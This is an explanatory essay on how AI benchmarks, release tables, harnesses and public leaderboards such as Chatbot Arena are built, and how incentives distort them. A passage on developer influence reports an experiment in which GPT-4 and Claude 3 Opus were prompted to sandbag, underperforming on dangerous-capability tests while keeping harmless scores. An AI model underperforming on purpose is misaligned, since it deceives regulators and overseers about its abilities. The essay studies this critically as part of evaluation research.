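# How AI progress is measured and forecast, and how incentives distort the measures

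## How AI capability is measured and who has a stake in the result

AI capability means what an AI system can do, such as answer examination questions, write software or get through a day's office work. It can't be measured directly, so researchers and companies estimate it from how the system performs on tasks they have chosen. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove into a surface and measured elevations from it.

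Companies now quote benchmark scores in product launches and to shareholders, and the European Union's AI Act relies on them to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Other figures compete with benchmark scores or build on them, including public votes between chatbots, trends in the length of task a model can finish, and forecasts. The people who produce these figures usually have a stake in them, such as money, a reputation or a policy, so anyone using a figure needs to know how its makers produced it and what they stood to gain.

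### From a question to a score

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) documents nearly every step in the making of a well-known benchmark, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers, ran the project. In one sample question, the contributor asks for the number of paired tendons supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail.

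A question like this could enter the exam only if several of the best models at the time got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempted submissions. About 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees, and 2,500 ended up in the public set. The organisers also kept a private held-out set of questions that model developers do not get to see. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably learned the public questions rather than the subjects they cover.

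A tester then picks an exact version of a model and its settings, including how much reasoning it may write out before it answers. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and retries during a test. The original runs used a minimal harness, with a standard instruction to give reasoning, a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Later testers supplied much more. A web summary also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* covers tests of Claude Mythos Preview by Anthropic, the AI company that made it. It reports that the model scored 56.8% on the exam on its own and 64.7% with web search, code execution and a long working memory, so the harness added about eight points.

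A model with web search can find answers to the exam, because people discuss the questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources, had a second model check the transcripts for answers the first had looked up, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

Phan and colleagues then graded the answers with a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which compared each answer with the stored one so that a decimal and the equivalent fraction would both count. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists known biases in such judges, including a preference for longer answers, for answers in certain positions and for models from the judge's own family. The same paper reports that a judge's ability hardly matters once it has a marking scheme. Changing the judge's reasoning effort moved its grades by at most 0.006. This is reassuring for the hummingbird question, where the stored answer is a single number.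 The reassurance is useful because o3-mini was also one of the models tested.

The last step is to calculate the score, with each correct answer adding one part in 2,500, or 0.04 of a percentage point. This step still involves choices, such as how to handle questions a model declines to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and still scored 53%. Across several test suites, it ranked at or near the top when an older model answered the refused questions in its place, and significantly lower where testers scored refusals as failures.

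### Four ways a score can mislead

In early 2025, the best model on the full exam was OpenAI's o1, which scored 8.0%. o3-mini scored 13.4%, but only on the text questions, because it could not read images. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year. Less than two years after the exam came out, Claude Mythos Preview scored 64.7% with tools, according to the web summary of Anthropic's tests.

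Those two numbers are not quite comparable. The later one includes tools, which account for about eight points of the difference. The earlier one is low partly because the organisers threw out questions that models could answer, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Even so, the score without tools rose from 8.0% to 56.8% in under two years. The exam is on its way to **saturation**, the point at which the best models score so high on a benchmark that their scores no longer distinguish them. MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, was already saturated, with leading models scoring above 90%, so the organisers wanted a harder exam.

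**Contamination** is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The model regularly solved problems that had appeared before 5 September 2021 but solved none of the later ones.

**Construct validity**, a concept from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A medical model in the same review identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but researchers found that it was detecting the chest drains doctors insert to treat the condition. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts the concept to machine learning through three cases: image recognition, weather prediction and the prediction of events in people's lives. Researchers want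 to draw a different kind of conclusion from a score in each case, and each conclusion needs its own assumptions, so it makes little sense to call a test valid in general. Phan and colleagues write that a high score on their own exam would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

**Goodhart's law** is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If customers choose models by their scores on multiple-choice tests, a developer can gain customers by training its model on the multiple-choice format, even if the training adds no knowledge.

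### The missing scale

A fifth difficulty would remain even if the questions were clean, valid and secret. Benchmark percentages don't have even units, as length and weight do, but people treat them as if they did when they plot scores over time and announce that progress has sped up or stalled. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka Vaintrob (2026) argues that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks, and that whoever picks the tasks stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others. If sixty of the problems happen to need the same trick, a model that learns it will jump in score, and the jump will look like a breakthrough on the chart.

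In a hypothetical example, three models come out a year apart, and each can do some share of short tasks and some share of long ones. Benchmark X contains 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, while benchmark Y contains 20 short and 80 long.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks solved | 20% | 70% | 90% | | |
| Long tasks solved | 0% | 10% | 60% | | |
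| Score on X | 16% | 58% | 84% | +42 | +26 |
| Score on Y | 4% | 22% | 66% | +18 | +44 |

Someone who plots X will report a slowdown and someone who plots Y will report an acceleration, even though the models are the same in both rows. The data give no reason to prefer one mix of tasks over the other. But both benchmarks rank the three models in the same order.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that measuring the speed of AI progress requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Getting from a score to such a scale takes two steps, first from the score to the skill being tested and then from that skill to what someone cares about. A pupil who scores six out of ten in mathematics is probably better at it than one who scores four, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. The value of an extra point also depends on the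 use. For an autopilot, nearly all the value may lie in the last fraction of a percent of reliability, while in scientific discovery even a rare success could be worth a great deal.

Lewis adds that the people who write benchmarks tune them, knowingly or not, to separate current models. The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam is a clear example. Benchmarks therefore change along with the models they measure. Vaintrob is less concerned about measures with a natural unit, such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Lewis doubts that anyone should take distances literally, even on a scale of working hours or on a capability index, which estimates a single score per model from many benchmarks.

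For many purposes it is enough to rank models, and there is decent evidence that benchmarks can do this. Moritz Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, points to image recognition in the 2010s. Models developed on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, ranked in largely the same order on ImageNet, a much bigger collection. Other researchers then built a deliberately different dataset from noisy web images, trained the main model designs on it from scratch, and got the same order again. The rankings carried over between datasets even though the accuracy figures did not, and Hardt regards the rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

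Language models seem to behave somewhat similarly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a single general dimension dominates the scores on thirty-nine benchmarks, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Lewis's post argued that if every available measure keeps improving, the exact shape of the curve usually doesn't matter for what people want to do with it. Another replied that AI writing had not improved even though every measure of it had.

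Lewis accepts that a higher-scoring model will probably do better. That ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models, but a government that wants to know whether progress is accelerating also needs to know how large the gaps between models are.

Rankings are also less reliable than they were in the years Hardt describes, when testers knew what a model had trained on. Models now train on much of the internet, and a weaker model may outrank a stronger one because it trained on more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training both models briefly on the same practice material before comparing them. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top, a problem known from voting theory.

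### Who gains from which result

AI developers mostly want high scores. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was soon quoting "around 82" for Llama, as The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) recounts. But many people benefit more from a low score, and the same person can want a high score on one test and a low one on another.

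| Who | What a high score can bring | What a low score can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Customers, investment, recruits | Lighter regulation, if the test covers dangerous abilities |
| Benchmark authors | Attention, as companies compete on the test | Proof at launch that the test is hard and the field needs it |
| Academic authors and reviewers | A record, which is easy to publish and quick to judge | A publishable finding that models fail at something |
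| Evaluators | Good relations with the developers who grant access | A name for rigour, and demand for more testing |
| Investors | A higher price for what they own | A lower price for what they want to buy |
| Forecasters | Vindication, if they predicted fast progress | Vindication, if they predicted slow progress |
| Governments | National prestige, or a case for regulating | A case for leaving industry alone |

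Humanity's Last Exam gave its question writers a reason to want low scores. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes ($5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500) and co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted. A question that models could answer earned nothing. This pushed the first scores towards zero, but the organisers said so in the paper, and they had promised a hard exam. When someone has a stake in a result, that alone is weak grounds for dismissing it, but it is a good reason to find out which choices they controlled.

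Developers can influence how well their models score. They can spend heavily on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. In their review, Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles. Developers could also make a model score badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In a 2024 experiment described in the review, researchers successfully prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The experiment showed that a developer could hide an ability from a regulator, but not that any developer has done so.

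Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They found these by following references and citations outwards from one influential paper. The publications are fairly consistent about incentives. Companies use benchmarks as marketing, and many benchmarks come from industry and focus on tasks with a high economic reward. Industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, and the prevailing tests favour firms with a lot of data and computing power. Academics are also under pressure, because careful evaluation takes time they could spend on a new model. Critics complain that publication has come to depend on numbers, with little credit for insight or explanation.

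The review searched for criticism and left out most papers that introduce benchmarks, so it cannot show how common the faults are. Its authors work for the European Commission, which has its own stake in how Europe tests AI.

Researchers who reviewed 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four came with the scripts needed to replicate the results, and no more than ten had repeated runs or a report of statistical significance. In a separate count, only nine of 30 models came with any report of overlap between training data and test questions. With so little disclosed, outsiders would struggle to notice if a developer inflated a score, whether deliberately or by accident. The counts don't show how often that happens. To find that out, someone has to obtain the questions, logs or results that a company chose not to publish.

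## Which scores companies report when they release a model

A company that releases a language model usually publishes an announcement with a table comparing the new model's benchmark scores with those of older models and rivals. The announcement is meant to sell the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model released in September 2026, opens with scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions two solved problems in black hole physics within a few lines of the price per million tokens (the fragments of text by which companies charge).

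When a company releases a model, it chooses which benchmarks to report, how to run them and which rival models to include. Any of these choices can change which model seems to be ahead, even if every reported score is accurate.

### What goes into the table

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogs every benchmark that eleven developers mentioned when they announced 139 models during 2025. Seven of the developers were American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four were Chinese. The researchers collected the benchmarks by hand from press releases and company blogs. They left out technical documents because they wanted to know how companies present models to the public. They also read what each benchmark's makers said it measured, to compare that with the companies' labels.

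The study found 231 benchmarks in the release announcements. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the release of only one model. Even the most popular, a set of competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. A customer comparing two announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

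Developers also disagreed about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench's makers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai listed it under reasoning, while xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who sees the test under two headings could easily mistake it for evidence of two abilities.

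Developers reported their models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had made or helped to make. Criticism of a benchmark did little to discourage developers from reporting scores on it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam came after the report.

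The study shows that announcements are hard to compare. It can't show that companies hid bad results, because Baack and colleagues saw only what companies published. Selective reporting, which means publishing only the favourable results, would produce this variation, but so would ordinary differences between products. The sample includes models that make images, sound or video, and coding tests don't apply to a video model. New abilities also need new tests, and all twelve strategic planning benchmarks dated from 2025.

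### Attempts, votes and luck

Even with a fixed benchmark, the tester chooses how many times a model tries each task and what counts as success. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so it succeeds at least once about 83% of the time. The chance that it succeeds all five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

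| What counts as success | Model that solves the task 30% of the time | Model that solves it 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One try, right | 30% | 70% |
| At least one of five right | 83% | 99.8% |
| Most of five right | 16% | 84% |
| All five right | 0.2% | 17% |

Each rule suits some uses. If a program can check the answers, as it often can with code, the user can discard the failures, so "at least one of five" is a fair measure of how useful the model is. For a company that lets a model answer customers unsupervised, the bottom row is the relevant one.

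Majority voting, in which the model answers several times and submits its most common answer, helps when the model is usually right and can hurt when it is usually wrong. The effect also depends on how often the wrong answers match each other. If they are all different, two correct answers out of five are enough to win the vote, and the weaker model scores 47% with voting instead of 16%.

The table assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others would score 30% under all four rules, so the gap between a model's scores under the different rules shows how consistent the model is, which a single headline score does not show.

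Luck matters most on short tests. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true success rate is 80%, the standard error of its score is about 7 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), and roughly one score in twenty would be more than 14 points off. Two equally good models could easily score 10 points apart on separate tests of this length. The gap is usually smaller when both take the same test, because harder problems lower both scores. Averaging over many runs removes the luck in individual attempts, but not the luck in which 30 problems are on the test. With 2,500 questions, as in Humanity's Last Exam, the standard error at the same success rate would be under one point.

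### Right once and right every time

Most release tables report success on a single try or better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) aims to measure how often a model gets easy things right every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

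Each model answered each question six times. The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six would all be right. That chance is 100% if all six answers are right, but 33% if five are, because ten of the fifteen possible draws include the wrong one. They multiplied the results for the four questions in a family to get the main score, which estimates how often sixteen answers (four to each question) would all be right.

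The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen tries at a question had to be correct. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on sixteen. A release table that gave only the single-try scores would make the two look close.

Inconsistent answers explain only part of the fall. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it was extremely consistent on any given question. Its score dropped to 92.4% because it kept failing a few particular questions, and missing one question fails the whole family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right some of the time.

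Results can also depend heavily on the exact prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong 72% of the time and the other three versions 3%. A benchmark that included only one of the four versions would have produced very different scores depending on which one it used.

Reasoning effort can matter just as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on the sixteen-answer measure at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about 86% at both settings. Higher effort takes more time and money, so a table of maximum-effort scores may reflect a setting that many customers never use.

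Kelly and colleagues kept a question in the exam only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at everyday requests. Six of the seven panel models came from Google and Anthropic, which may have tilted the questions towards the weaknesses of those companies' models. People working without calculators or other tools answered 91% of the final set's original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did. Nobody tested whether a person could get sixteen out of sixteen.

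Google had a stake in the outcome, and a Gemini model graded the answers, yet OpenAI's models took first and second place. Counting refusals as failures was the decision most open to suspicion, since only Anthropic's models refused. It lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four points. But the researchers published the alternative figures, and not penalising refusals and other missing answers would only have swapped three pairs of adjacent models in the ranking.

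### The harness and ARC-AGI-3

The number of attempts and the amount of effort changed scores on Humanity's First Exam by tens of points. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness has changed scores by even more. This benchmark, the third from ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level, compared with the median person who completed that level. A score of 100% means it finished every level at least as efficiently as the median person for that level.

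OpenAI's models did badly at first. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two employees traced much of the problem to the official harness. After every action the harness threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. When the record of play grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The employees kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. (Setting 38.3% against the better-known 7.8% would exaggerate the gain, because the two scores come from different sets of games.)

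OpenAI argues for an adapted harness on the grounds that it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a test that removes the reasoning measures something no customer would buy. This is a good argument. A government that wants to know the most a skilled user could get from a model also needs the score from a harness that suits that model. But OpenAI sells the programming interface that it tells testers to use, and the post ends by recommending it.

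According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but ruled out any harness that is built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

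ARC Prize began to publish results from both a standard harness and an adapted one. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested the model on the unpublished games at six levels of effort. On the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapted harness kept the model's hidden reasoning and summarised long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted for OpenAI |
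|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run with the adapted harness also cost less than the best standard run, about $19,000 against $26,000. Reasoning effort barely changed the score with the adapted harness, but it made a difference of 45 points with the standard one, where a little reasoning did worse than none. OpenAI put the highest of the twelve scores at the top of its announcement, in a sentence that doesn't mention a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day. Anyone who looked could find them, but the company's interest affected which of the two true scores most people saw.

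The choice of harness matters even more for comparisons between companies. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so on the adapted harness. On the standard one it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Anthropic's model therefore leads by nearly nine points when both models use the standard harness. OpenAI's model leads by 21 points if its 100% is compared with Fable's 79%, but in that comparison only OpenAI's model has a harness that suits it.

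A fair comparison of adapted harnesses would need one for Claude too. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives some evidence of how much that might help. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. Two older Claude models together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% with the official harness, reached 95%. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raises the totals somewhat. Chollet's rule would probably exclude a harness like this. Still, the results suggest that with enough help the leading models would all score near 100% and saturate the benchmark.

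ARC Prize argues for keeping the standard harness because it gives every company the same minimal interface, and because a truly general intelligence should be able to handle it. I think the first reason is enough to justify using the harness for a ranking.

A rival can also be missing from the comparison. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Claude Fable 5, its obvious competitor, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. OpenAI's 99.9% could therefore be compared only with the scores of weaker models.

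### Leaderboards outside the companies' control

Public leaderboards take many of these decisions away from the companies, because one organisation tests every model in the same way. That organisation must combine the results from many tasks into one ranking, and the method it picks affects how easily a developer could cheat. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) works out how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. It uses the mathematics of elections, treating each task as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a task's test questions as a bribe to make that voter rank one model first.

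Scores are usually averaged across tasks, so a developer who cheats would gain most by starting with the tasks where the model has the most room to improve. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, covers 57 subjects. A model that trails the leader by 10 points on average needs 570 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 50% on its weakest subjects and training raises each of them to 100%, twelve subjects are enough.

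Another method, the mean win rate, calculates the share of models that a given model equals or beats on each task, then averages those shares. A jump from 50% to 100% on one subject then raises a model's score only according to how many other models it overtakes on that subject. Among 22 models tested on MMLU, the typical model would need to train on 16 subjects to come first under plain averaging, and on 44 or 45 under the mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning tasks and results for 4,507 models, the figures were 13 and 22 tasks.

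Models already near the top pose the greatest danger. On MMLU, two models besides the leader could have taken first place under plain averaging by training on five subjects or fewer, but none could have under the mean win rate.

A weakness of the win rate is that the ranking depends on which other models are on the list. HELM, a public evaluation project that had used it, switched to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason. The win rate would be a poor choice for a release announcement because the company picks the rivals. Gordienko and colleagues also assume that training on a task produces a perfect score and doesn't lower scores on other tasks, which favors the cheater. Their numbers describe how much cheating a leaderboard could withstand and aren't evidence that anyone has cheated, although contamination does happen, notably in coding.

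For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how far they rely on these rankings. They recruited the participants through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. Seven knew that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks, and one mentioned Meta's private testing of many versions of Llama 4. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors", rough guides for narrowing down a long list of models. One participant described a ranking as a way to "limit my search space".

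That conclusion is slightly too simple. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and by the researchers' count only three used them to filter models. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. The study is too small to show how common any of this is, but it does suggest a reason why someone might keep using a ranking they distrust. All three participants who worked on language processing said that peer reviewers expect a comparison with the highest-scoring models. Reviewers had asked one participant why a paper didn't use a larger model, which the participant lacked the computing power to run.

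Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use. Their only unanimous preference was for rankings based on people's votes over rankings based on fixed tests.

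## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of Llama 4

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023, is the best-known ranking based on people's votes. Its owners later renamed it LMArena and then Arena. Visitors write their own questions, so developers can't get a fixed list in advance. By June 2026, visitors had compared answers more than 10 million times, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

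In April 2025, Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download. Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before the launch. The Arena disputed much of the paper, and the main disagreement was over how much a company gains by testing many versions and putting forward the best.

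### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types a request, and the site sends it to two models and shows both answers without names. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The simplest ranking would count how often each model wins, but that would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model a rating R. The chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is then

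P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Only the difference between the ratings matters. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is 0.56, and A's chance of winning is 1 ÷ 1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of votes, which a user would hardly notice. A lead of 400 means winning 91%.

A program searches for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most likely. It can compare models that voters have never seen side by side. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, A should be 200 points ahead of C and beat it in 76% of votes. This works only if a chain of votes connects every model to every other, and if the models' relative strengths stay much the same whatever people ask. Many people call the ratings Elo scores, after the chess system that the site used at first.

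An Arena rating measures which answers voters prefer, and they don't always prefer the more accurate one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that answers with bulleted lists, or of a particular length, tend to do well. The voters also aren't a cross-section of the public. Singh and colleagues believe that software developers are overrepresented, and mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

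### The two Mavericks

Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said Maverick had the best ratio of performance to cost in its class, and cited as evidence a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the model. That rating put the experimental version just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

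The experimental version was a different model from the Maverick that people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's documents described the experimental one as optimised for conversation. Meta disclosed this difference, but in a sentence that a hurried reader would take to be about the downloadable model. Willison told The Verge that the second-place ranking had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print.

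The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with a lot of emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site's style control setting estimates how much voters reward length and formatting and adjusts the ratings for it. With this setting on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. The Arena also tested the version that Meta had released, which ranked 32nd as of 12 April.

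Ranks exaggerate differences where many models have similar ratings, and The Decoder warned that the gaps were often marginal. Still, length and formatting seem to explain only a small part of the fall from second to 32nd. The ranks don't show whether the experimental model was better in other ways or pleased voters through qualities that style control doesn't measure, such as a friendly tone.

The Arena said Meta's reading of the Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He blamed the uneven quality that users reported on early problems in the services running the model.

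The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. But a year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, had published rules limiting the leaderboard to models that third parties could use. On a plain reading, those rules excluded the experimental Maverick, which the Arena listed anyway.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving on bad terms to start a rival company, but on this point his account matches Meta's own announcement.

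### An audit of the leaderboard

Singh and most of the other lead researchers on *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They acknowledge that the study began with a grievance. In 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. When they asked the organisers, they learned that some companies were testing several versions in private.

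Singh and colleagues compiled records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The public records leave out private models, so the researchers also collected 5,800 contests from the live site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and credited a model to a company if its answers consistently named that company. This method can misidentify models. The collection period also covered the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had an unusual amount to test.

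Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta in March alone, 10 from Google over the three months, one from the small company Reka, and none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. But the researchers couldn't see the private models' scores, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta had gained from choosing among them.

Some models also appeared far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, while the highest figure for a Reka model was 3.3%. This imbalance makes the ratings of rarely shown models less precise and gives the developers of popular models more data. It does not by itself push a rating up or down, because the formula takes account of which models faced each other.

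The Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had all but stopped showing, often without notice. This affected 89% of fully open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, a modest difference. Retirement can distort ratings if the questions change afterwards. Requests in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a model that was good at Russian but had been retired by then would have kept too low a rating. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the order of the others.

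Developers can use voters' requests to train their next models. A company that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request the model receives, while other developers could ask for only a fifth of the data involving their models. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Of the requests sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

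To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount of training, changing only the share of Arena data. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
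|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's "112%" gain. If voters had the same preferences as the judge, it would correspond to about 200 rating points against that opponent. Singh and colleagues regard the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model learned the patterns of one test without improving in general. That is possible, but a model could also become much better at answering ordinary requests without scoring higher on a multiple-choice test like MMLU. The experiment shows that Arena data can substantially improve a model's performance on Arena-like requests. It isn't evidence that any company trained on the data, or that the improvement would be useless elsewhere.

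### How luck favours the best of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 variants that all have a true rating of 1400, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. This is realistic, since about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give an error of that size. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will appear to have a rating of about 1420, even though it is no better than the others.

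| Equally good variants tested | How much too high the best one looks, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

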